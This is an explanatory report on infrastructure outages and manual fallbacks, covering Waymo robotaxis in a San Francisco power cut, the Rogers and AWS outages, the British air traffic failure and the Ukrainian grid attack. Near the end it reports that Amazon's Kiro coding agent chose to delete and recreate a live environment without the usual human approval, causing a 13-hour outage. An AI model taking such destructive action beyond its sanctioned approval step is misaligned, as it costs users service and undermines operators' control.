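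Years of normal operation would not reveal the problem, because cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks, so their requests are spread out and a small staff can handle them. A power cut is a shared-cause failure, in which many cars need help at the same time for the same reason. If all the workers serve one national pool, a backlog in San Francisco could also delay cars in Los Angeles, although nobody has reported that this happened.

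### Letting the cars go without an answer

Suppose each car waits only 30 seconds for an answer and then proceeds as it would at any four-way stop. The jam disappears, because three requests an hour now delay a car by at most a minute and a half. But the workers still answer only about half the requests, so cars go ahead without confirmation 1,200 times an hour. If a worker would have told the car to stay put in one in a hundred of those cases, cars enter a junction when they should not 12 times an hour.

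Most of those 12 might cause no harm, since a car can still brake for anything it detects. But the change shifts risk from people stuck in traffic to people crossing dark streets. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Its cars could usually get a quick answer when uncertain, so that record is weaker evidence about cars that proceed without one.

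Workers could reduce the danger by first answering the cars with the highest estimated uncertainty. If those estimates are good, most of the 12 would be in the half that gets an answer. But the estimates may be least reliable in unusual conditions, which is also when the queue is longest.

The car could also pull over to the kerb while it waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that the engineering standard for driving automation should set minimum requirements for a safe stop.

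Under that standard, a level 4 car has to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not. Stopping in a lane may protect the passenger, but it creates a hazard for an ambulance behind the car.

### Management, fleet design or an exceptional night

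Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo could not support so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble.

The record partly supports this. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, long enough in the invented example for nearly half the fleet to get stuck. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline during an earlier emergency without an effective response. But suspending service at the first dark signal would also have caused problems, because the power cut disrupted trains and people needed another way to travel. A limit on the backlog of requests would be a better trigger. Waymo could,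 for example, stop accepting new trips when the average wait for an answer passes one minute.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, as the city's reports peaked afterwards. A car returning to its depot has to pass more dark signals and may send workers more confirmation requests, so recalling cars can lengthen the queue of requests it is meant to shorten. Recalling them early, while workers still have time to answer, avoids much of this problem.

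Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Smith suggests that this is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose five cars are waiting in a line and a worker responds to the fourth one first. It can't move until the cars ahead do, and by then the traffic has changed and it may have to request help again. A system that recognised the line would handle the first car's request first. Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not described how its queue of requests worked that night.

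Waymo emphasised the scale of the power cut. It called the dark signals the main cause of the city's gridlock and said that its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. It also acknowledged that the rule dated from its early deployment and said it was now adapting the rule to its current scale. This fits Koopman's criticism, because the company had enlarged its fleet without changing the rule enough. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the event was exceptional, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time".

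These explanations are compatible, since a larger staff, an earlier suspension or a better queue could each have reduced the jam. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. Testing the car alone, or one car with one worker, would not have found this failure.

### What Waymo changed

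By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. In the example, this would work if it cut each car's requests from three an hour to below 1.5.

Marking a region as having a power cut gives the cars more autonomy, since they pass more junctions without confirmation, and replaces thousands of separate approvals with one decision about the whole area. The benefit depends on how quickly someone recognises the power cut and whether the cars are right more often when they know about it. Waymo has published no results that show this.

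At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, the company would not say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's programme manager for incident response could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

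Extra staff also need to give good answers. Every driverless car company questioned by Senator Markey's office (2026) claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous remote advice, but the office found that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this. A worker hurrying through a backlog could therefore clear the jam but give a car dangerous advice that it follows.

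### What California's regulators did in 2026

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stopped (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the figure three weeks later but still claimed that such data are generally confidential. The city therefore still did not have the times and locations of the stops, which it wanted for emergency planning.

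In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. In August, they approved the company's expansion across more of California (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the power cut as evidence that stopped cars could block its buses and trams. Staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for judging whether the cars can operate safely on the road.

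The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size or operating area without suspending its whole permit.

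The hotline rule addresses the dispatchers' 53-minute call, but the DMV's announcement lists no similar deadline for answering requests from the cars. An order to leave could cause a surge of these requests if hundreds of cars have to drive out through junctions where the traffic lights are out. The order would work best for a single fire or crash, where only a few cars have to move.

Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including whether several of their cars stopped at once, which would help regulators identify shared causes. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines the term as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, receives advice and then drives off by itself doesn't meet this definition.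 More than 96% of Waymo's long stops during the power cut ended with the car driving itself away, so the new reports would have omitted most of them.

### Fireworks, a flood and police hand signals

Waymo's changes do not appear to have faced a comparable power cut by early December 2026, but other events have tested how its fleet copes when many cars meet the same difficulty.

On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks. Others later stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor asked the state to require proof that fleets can cope with extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones. Koopman had made a similar demand after the power cut, with an earthquake as the test, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises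 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo acted sooner when a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026 than it had in the power cut. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A storm forecast gives a company time to act, which a substation fire does not, so this is only limited evidence that Waymo would respond faster to another power cut.

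Two days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. California had already banned them from its freeways that month. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police often direct traffic during power cuts. Police did so in San Francisco in December 2025, so a car that handled dark signals perfectly could still have needed help that night.

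### One approval for many controllers

Human approval normally protects against a controller's mistakes. In San Francisco it also helped the effects of the power cut spread to the roads and then to the emergency services, because each car waiting for permission took up part of a street. Any infrastructure with many controllers and few approvers has the same weakness if delays cause harm.

Suppose an electricity company has 500 battery sites, each with an AI controller that needs approval for unusual commands. If a storm disturbs the grid and all 500 controllers send a request at once, an operator who takes 30 seconds over each request will need more than four hours to finish. Limiting how often each controller may send requests, as the attention budget in RTE's competition did, doesn't prevent this backlog, because one request per site is enough to cause it.

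The company could instead let the operator approve one response for all the sites in a region. This takes seconds, but a mistake then affects every site at once, so the operator might try the response at ten sites first. Each controller also needs a default action that is tolerable for as long as the queue could last. A battery, for example, might hold its present output, within its operating limits, until someone answers.

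Before the storm, the company can check the arrangement by estimating how many requests each controller would make in the worst event they could all face together, multiplying that by the number of controllers, and comparing the total with the number of requests the staff on duty can answer. An average from normal days would be the wrong number to use. A drill should then include a slow network and operators busy with other emergencies, since the event that triggers the requests is likely to cause both.

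## The Rogers and Amazon network outages

Communications companies often use their own network to repair it. On 8 July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services across the country, and its engineers lost contact with the broken equipment and one another. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's data-centre regions took many companies' websites and apps offline. AI caused neither outage. The decisive error came from staff at Rogers and from conventional automation at Amazon.

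### One deleted filter

A router passes data towards its destination using a table of routes. At Rogers, distribution routers collected traffic from each area and passed it to core routers, which connected the network to the internet and to other phone companies. A filter on the distribution routers limited which of the internet's hundreds of thousands of routes they announced to the core routers.

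At 4:43 a.m., Rogers staff deleted this filter while tidying up the configuration during an upgrade. The distribution routers then sent the core routers far more routes than they could store, and the core routers crashed within minutes. Rogers had not limited how many routes each core router would accept. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian communications regulator, the CRTC, found that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

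The upgrade had seven phases, and this was the sixth. Rogers had rated the first phase as high risk, but its risk software counted earlier successes in a change's favour and had lowered the rating to low by the sixth. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people. The earlier phases involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence that deleting this filter was safe. A company could make the same mistake with an AI controller by granting it more autonomy after a run of good decisions. Those decisions should count only towards autonomy for similar actions in similar conditions.

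Rogers' mobile and fixed services failed together because both used the same core network, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners called the shared core a common design choice that balances cost against performance, rather than a flaw. But it left customers who had both a Rogers mobile and a Rogers home phone with no second way to call for help.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

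| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | Staff delete the filter |
| 4:58 a.m. | The core routers can no longer process traffic |
| 6:00 a.m. | Rogers' technology chief tells two competitors about the outage and warns of possible cyberattacks |
| 8:39 a.m. | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 911 emergency network |
| 8:54 a.m. | Rogers first tells its customers, on Twitter |
| About 7 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
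| 8:32 p.m. | Rogers restores a first large group of customers |
| 7:00 a.m., 9 July | The outage ends |

Engineers normally reach distant routers through a management network, which carries commands and error logs instead of customers' data. Rogers' management network ran over the core that had just failed, and the control centre had no backup link from another company. Technicians therefore had to travel to the equipment to read its logs.

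They also had trouble talking to each other, because most of them used Rogers for phone and home internet. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers sent SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites.

Rogers had made several changes to the network that night, and without the logs, engineers could not tell which one to undo. They first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers. Once they knew the cause, they reconnected mobile customers gradually so that millions of phones would not all try to register at once. Rogers had learned to do this from an outage in April 2021.

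### Emergency calls from phones that still had a signal

When a mast loses power, nearby phones search for another network, which let some Portuguese customers call 112 during the Iberian blackout. Rogers' masts kept transmitting throughout its outage even though its core network was down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and could not complete a 911 call. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when the core briefly recovered, and some newer phones automatically switched to a competitor.

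This partial failure was worse for emergency calls than a complete one would have been. Removing the SIM card could have let a phone use another company's network, but Rogers didn't tell its customers this during the outage.

Public warnings also failed. The company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts learned of the outage from news reports and then contacted Rogers. Rogers' system could receive alerts but could not send them to phones, and it did not successfully broadcast one until 4:25 p.m. on 9 July. Many of Rogers' television and radio stations could not receive alerts because they relied on the same core network.

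The outage also disrupted hospitals, transport, energy companies, all three levels of government and Interac, which handles electronic payments for Canadian banks. Rogers noted that many critical care services and major infrastructure customers had backup connections. The public version of the review leaves out how many emergency calls failed and does not estimate harm to patients.

### What changed in Canada

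Most of the remedies were voluntary. At the federal industry department's request, 12 communications companies signed a nonbinding agreement in September 2022 to carry each other's emergency calls, lend each other equipment and staff, and inform the public within two hours of declaring a critical outage. Xona Partners calculated that even under the two-hour target, Rogers' first public notice could have come roughly three hours after the failure, instead of just over four. The CRTC did impose one interim rule requiring companies to report a major outage to it within two hours of becoming aware of it.

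Carrying a competitor's emergency calls is difficult. Nobody knows whether the other networks could have absorbed more than 10 million Rogers mobile customers at once, and phones have to disconnect from the failed network before they can use another. Xona therefore recommended tests that reproduce the 2022 outage, in which the core network failed but the masts kept working.

Rogers set limits on its routers, changed its risk software, gave emergency staff SIM cards from other companies, and built a management network separate from the one that carries customer data. According to the CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, these measures addressed the cause of the outage. Rogers also decided to spend 261 million Canadian dollars on separate cores for mobile and fixed services. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that this project was still a "work in progress" two years after the outage.

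The management network matters most for fallbacks in general, because a fallback must not depend on the system it replaces. A company can check this by listing what each step of a repair requires, such as a phone line, a password or a network map. Staff need another source for anything that the failed system normally provides. For example, a waterworks' AI controller might run in a distant data centre. If the operators' screens also reach the pumps through that data centre, manual operation won't work as a fallback if the data centre fails.

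Rogers's emergency drills before 2022 had not revealed the shortage of SIM cards or the missing link to the control centre. Tabletop drills can easily miss such problems because everyone's phone still works. Cutting one site off from the network for an afternoon would be a better test.

### What a domain name record does

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, but people and programs use names, such as amazon.com. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names into addresses. A DNS record lists the addresses for a name, and a program looks up the record before it connects. If the record is empty, the program cannot connect, even if all the computers the record should list are working.

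In October 2025 this happened to DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing. Many companies and many of AWS's own services store data in it. Its domain name in the Northern Virginia region points to a large, changing set of load balancers, machines that share out incoming requests. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like this one have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and automation updates them constantly as machines fail or join. People could not update them as quickly by hand.

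### Two copies of one controller

AWS divided the work between two programs. The Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which load balancers each name should lead to. The Enactor copied the plan into the DNS records. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate locations, so that losing one location would not stop the updates.

An Enactor checked that a plan was newer than the one in force before applying it, but did not check again during the updates. This was normally enough because the updates finished quickly, but on the night of 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in the table are invented, but the sequence of events follows AWS's account.

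| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the current plan, then gets delayed while applying it |
| 2 | The Planner writes many more plans, up to plan 120 |
| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 120 everywhere and starts deleting plans that are much older |
| 4 | Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 120 with plan 100, relying on its earlier check |
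| 5 | Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100, which removes every address from the record |

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a newer plan. The Planner could still produce correct plans, but the record stayed empty until engineers repaired it by hand.

Each Enactor followed its rules, but the way two copies interacted caused the outage. The extra copies protected DynamoDB against the loss of a location, but they also made this conflict possible. They could not protect against a design error that all three shared. A company that runs two copies of an AI controller for safety would therefore need a rule for which copy is in charge, as well as a backup of a different design.

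### A short repair and a long recovery

The record emptied at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to DNS in 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had applied temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and restored important repair tools. As at Rogers, the failure had disabled tools that engineers needed to fix it. They restored the record at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again within 15 minutes.

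The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours longer. Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software used DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines. While the database was unreachable, the software gradually lost its claim to those machines and could not start new virtual servers on them, though servers that were already running kept working.

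When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to reclaim all the machines at once. If it could process 1,000 machines a minute and each attempt expired after five minutes, a queue of 3,000 machines would clear in three minutes. With 50,000 waiting, most attempts would expire before their turn, and new attempts would lengthen the queue. AWS called the actual failure "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the software. New servers were starting again by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings left many without a connection, and EC2 did not recover fully until 1:50 p.m.

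That backlog then disrupted another automatic system, which runs health checks to test whether equipment is working. It checked new servers before they had a network connection. The checks failed, and the system removed healthy equipment from service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off part of this automation and brought the equipment back.

Many other services failed at some point during the night and morning. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence, and some customers could not sign in to AWS. The outage also took ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Some companies outside Virginia lost service too, because Redshift, a data analysis service, looked up certain users' permissions in Virginia for customers worldwide.

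Customers who kept a copy of their database in another region could still use it, although the data it received from Virginia was out of date for a time. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems. Its designers had prepared for an account-checking system failing to respond, but the system responded with wrong information.

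### Checks that do not share the controller's error

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, because other regions ran the same design. It promised to correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on. In its account, AWS does not explain how it kept the records up to date in the meantime. A company that uses one AI controller at hundreds of sites should prepare to switch it off everywhere, which would require every site to use its fallback at once.

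The Enactor already checked its own commands, but that check became outdated along with the plan. A better check would be built into the system that stores the DNS records. At the moment of each write, that system could reject any plan older than the current one and any change that would leave a busy service with no addresses. Neither rule would depend on why the Enactor sent the command. Engineers sometimes need to empty a record to retire a service, but this is rare enough for a person to approve each case.

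The missing limit at Rogers would have worked the same way, by rejecting excess routes whatever their source. Both operating limits would be in the equipment that receives the command, so neither would depend on the sender's reasoning.

A check can also do damage. AWS's health checks removed working equipment, so AWS decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. An AI monitor that can disconnect power stations would need a similar limit.

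### Later outages, with and without AI agents

On 12 November 2026 an outage at Microsoft cut off email and other services for about a day. Microsoft had two gateway systems of different designs to direct traffic. When its Teams service had trouble on one, it switched to the other, which email also used. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the extra load exposed a fault present since July. As servers stopped responding, automatic software moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes the combined load as within the normal operating range, so the outage would not have happened without the hidden fault. Even so, the case shows that a backup independent of the failed system can spread the failure if it cannot carry the extra load.

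The next day a router problem in Arkansas disrupted radar and radio links for US air traffic control, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. TechSpot's *How one malfunctioning router in Arkansas grounded every flight in America* (2026) describes far more traffic than the network normally handled, much like the flood at Rogers. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials ruled out cyberattacks and blamed that month's outages on companies patching far more software flaws than before, many of them found by AI. That explanation would make AI an indirect cause, but it fits the air traffic outage poorly. According to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026), the head of the FAA told Congress that the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line.

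AI agents were more directly involved in two smaller incidents at Amazon. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a tool that shows AWS customers their costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and that nobody else had to approve the change.

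Amazon blamed "user error" in setting those permissions, said this could have happened with any tool, and pointed out that the incident affected one service in one region. Both accounts can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible but the agent chose it. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen something less drastic. Kiro normally needs human approval before acting, but the broad permissions let it act without that approval. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

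The other incident came in March 2026, during a series of failures on Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was free to reject the advice, but checking it against the same wiki would not have revealed the error. Comparing the advice with the live system's current settings would have been a more independent check.

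## Falling back to manual work: British air traffic in 2023 and the Ukrainian grid in 2015

When a company switches off a faulty controller, as Amazon did with its DNS automation, its customers get only as much service as the fallback can provide. Fallback capacity is the share of normal service that a company can maintain without the controller. Operators fell back to manual work in two failures that did not involve AI controllers. In August 2023 British air traffic control lost the software that processes flight plans. Staff working manually kept aircraft safe but could process less than a tenth of the usual number of plans. In December 2015 three Ukrainian electricity companies lost remote control of their substations, and crews restored power by hand within hours.

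### One flight plan stops two systems

Before a flight, an airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, uses software to pick out the British part of each route and pass it to air traffic controllers. At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

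Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints to the airline's list, as it normally does. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched the airline's original list for the exit point. That point was missing, and so was the next one along the route, because Eurocontrol had added both. The software then searched for Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, and accepted a match. But the DVL in the airline's list was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

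The flight now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software shut down, as its designers intended, to keep wrong data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. All this took less than 20 seconds. The plan was valid under international rules, and the software had already processed more than 15 million other plans.

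The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It could cope with a fire or a broken machine, but not with an input that the software couldn't handle. NATS uses backups that run different software for its radio and radar systems, but told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that developing and testing one for flight plans would cost too much. Neither NATS nor its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of another air traffic company that had one.

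Two copies of an AI model would share this weakness, much as Amazon's Enactors shared a design error. Designers can protect the backup by withholding the input that stopped the main system, which is cheaper than developing a second design. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have done this.

### A safeguard lost in an upgrade

The panel thought the software should have set the plan aside and carried on. NATS replied that the software couldn't determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. Dropping a plan can also be dangerous, because later messages may amend it. These are good reasons not to delete a plan, but weaker reasons not to hand it to a person. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, so the software could have passed them a few problem plans and shut down only if there were too many to handle.

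In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have detected that the result made no sense, sent the flight plan to staff and continued processing the others. According to an addendum to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, the supplier largely rewrote the software in 2021 and left this check out. NATS had not known about the check, so it had no reason to notice its removal. The regulator had audited neither version because it considered the safety risk low.

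A supplier that replaces an AI model could remove a useful behaviour in the same way if nobody has listed that behaviour as a requirement. Before installing an upgrade, the company can feed the new version deliberately faulty inputs and check that the rest of the service keeps running.

### A buffer that goes out of date

NATS stores the next four hours of flight plans, so air traffic controllers still had data after the software stopped. But stored plans go out of date. If an aircraft leaves 40 minutes late and takes a different route, someone has to correct its plan by hand. NATS told the panel that after about two hours, staff can no longer keep up with the changes. In its final report, NATS therefore saw little benefit in storing more than four hours of plans. An AI controller's last forecast or schedule would also go out of date if staff used it as a fallback.

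NATS had to limit traffic before the stored flight plans ran out, because it can't call back flights already in the air. The table shows NATS's traffic limits alongside the progress of the repair.

| Time | Repair | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | Main system and backup stop | No limit |
| 9:06 a.m. | Engineers on site call a specialist at home | No limit |
| 11:00 a.m. | The specialist is travelling to the control centre | 360 |
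| 11:47 a.m. | The specialist arrives | 360 |
| 12:30 p.m. | Full restarts have failed | 60 |
| 12:39 p.m. | NATS calls the supplier | 60 |
| 1:00 p.m. | Engineers have isolated the flight plan | 30 |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 6:03 p.m. | Normal operation | No limit |

The software typically processes 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times. At 800 an hour,

fallback capacity = 60 / 800 = 7.5%.

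The result is about 9% at 700 plans an hour and 7% at the peak rate of 900. The flight limits give a similar figure. NATS said the first limit, 360 flights an hour, was about 75% of expected demand. That implies demand of about 480 flights an hour, so the final limit of 30 was about 6% of demand. Actual traffic was higher because the limits did not apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighbours.

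The loss looks much smaller over the whole day. NATS (2023) reported that 5,592 flights used UK airspace, 74% of the 7,536 it had forecast. Most of those flights depended on stored plans or on the hours when the software was working, so the daily figure is a poor measure of the manual fallback. If the repair had taken another day, traffic would have been much closer to the 7.5%. Once the software was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes, which would have taken roughly 50 hours by hand.

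### What "safe" left out

NATS found no air safety incidents resulting from the failure, even though it happened on one of the busiest days of the year. But airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed for more than three hours. Some did not get home until the following weekend. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

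Stopping flights also harmed some people's health. Some passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled passenger waited two days at an airport in Portugal and was in considerable pain by the time she returned to Britain. The panel could not measure how common such harm was, because the airlines refused to help it survey their passengers.

Earlier warning would have reduced the disruption. Airlines and airports received their first formal notice at 10:45 a.m., more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of it from the BBC. Airlines told the panel they would rather hear about a problem even if it is then quickly solved. NATS worried that such warnings might cause unnecessary disruption, but it could avoid much of that disruption by warning airlines without yet asking them to cancel flights.

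### Why the repair took almost six hours

The engineers on site covered 50 to 60 systems each and could not do a full restart by themselves. The specialist was on call at home because it was a public holiday. They tried to fix the problem remotely until 10:12 a.m., and the specialist then took an hour and a half to reach the site.

Restarting the software could not have solved the problem, because the flight plan was at the front of a queue in another system. That system sent the plan again whenever the connection returned, and the software shut down each time. Engineers had paused new messages but did not realise that the plan was in a separate queue. The error log recorded a failure but did not clearly identify the plan.

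NATS contacted its own design expert after more than three hours and the supplier after more than four. The supplier, which understood how the two systems worked together, found a solution within half an hour. The panel also blamed poor documentation of how the systems connected and the lack of one person in charge of the whole incident.

Automatic processing returned 1 hour and 48 minutes after NATS called the supplier. To restore it before the first flight limits at 11:00 a.m., NATS would have had to call by about 9:12, only 40 minutes after the failure. The repair might have taken longer if NATS had called earlier, since the supplier said that NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes. Companies can still set a deadline for calling for help by subtracting the likely time for an expert repair from the useful life of the buffer. NATS's escalation procedure had no such deadline,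 and NATS has since recommended adding guidance on when to call suppliers.

### The price of a larger manual fallback

NATS had seven terminals at its Swanwick control centre for entering flight plans, because staff normally correct only the few that the software rejects. It had more terminals at Prestwick in Scotland, but staff there were not trained to enter full plans.

NATS estimated that processing 80% of the usual volume by hand would require about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff could prevent all the losses of a day like 28 August, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. More typing would also mean more errors, which NATS considered an unacceptable safety risk. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel agreed that manual work could not replace most of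 the automation but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

For this task, a company can do more by stopping one bad input from disabling the software than by hiring people to replace it. A different automatic backup would also help, even if it handled only routine flights and left the rest to staff.

### Ukraine's crews and their trucks

On 23 December 2015 a cyberattack disconnected more than 50 substations run by three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer operate the substations remotely, so they sent engineers to do it by hand. One company had 30 substations back after three hours. The three companies restored power within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), but were still operating substations manually more than two months later.

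The US energy news service E&E News reported that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. A US homeland security official credited the recovery to "folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". At the substations, the crews had to close breakers, the switches that connect power lines.

| | British air traffic | Ukrainian electricity |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Automatic processing of flight plans | Remote control of substations |
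| Manual work | Entering plans for as long as the failure lasts | Visiting substations and closing breakers |
| Service from the manual fallback | About 7% to 9% of normal | Power restored within six hours |
| Time without normal automation | Almost six hours | More than two months |

Ukraine's companies went without their automation for far longer, yet restored far more of their service, mainly because they had less manual work to do. A breaker stays closed after a crew leaves, so electricity keeps flowing. If a visit takes an hour including travel, ten crews can cover 50 substations in five hours. British staff would have had to enter another 800 flight plans every hour, however many they had already entered.

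The Ukrainian power companies also had trained crews within driving distance of equipment that the crews could work by hand. A company needs the training, the nearby staff and the usable equipment. NATS, for example, had usable terminals in a staffed building at Prestwick, but they added nothing to its fallback capacity because the staff weren't trained to use them.

The Ukrainian companies were still working under operational constraints after they had restored power to every customer, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Without remote control, a company has to send staff to each new fault. If a storm opened breakers at 50 substations again, customers could wait another five hours, while an operator with a working screen might restore power in minutes. Because fallback capacity depends on conditions, a company should calculate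 it for bad days as well as calm ones.

The case was also fairly easy. The attack did little damage to the power equipment, so closing a breaker was enough to restore power. It affected only a small share of Ukraine's customers, and SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on the national power system as low. After the Iberian blackout, by contrast, most substations had no live grid nearby to reconnect to.

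### Whether newer systems can still run by hand

After the attack, US officials and companies debated whether more automated grids could recover in the same way. The chief executive of one large electricity company told a conference that the industry could run manually, because "we used to do it". That is weak evidence that today's staff could, since they may never have done it or may have lost the skill. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, pointed out that manual control is harder for a company spread across several states than for one in a small region.

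Three US grid security specialists proposed adding people and non-programmable controls at the most important sites. Cris Thomas, of the security company Tenable, called manual operation at the expense of better cyberdefence "a step backward", according to E&E News. Thomas has a point about attacks, since a defence that works prevents the power cut. But better defences would not have helped in Britain, where nobody attacked the software. Manual controls are also useful after accidents, if people can keep up with the task.

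There appears to be no public count from 2025 or 2026 of how many automated sites could still run by hand. Spain's uncontrollable solar plants and unfamiliar ambulance radios suggest that companies can't assume manual operation will work. K-water's plans for unmanned operation could leave fewer people close enough to take over.

Falling back to manual work can also require too many actions, because automation lets a company coordinate far more devices than its crews could visit. If each visit took an hour, ten crews would need five hours to cover 50 substations but 200 hours to cover 2,000 battery sites.

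For systems with thousands of devices, each site needs a simple local controller that takes over automatically. Crews then have to visit only the sites where the local controller fails.

Expertise can also disappear while the equipment stays in use. NATS planned to replace its flight-plan systems by 2015, but now expects to do so in 2030. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel warned that the staff who know how to maintain the old systems will in effect have retired by then.

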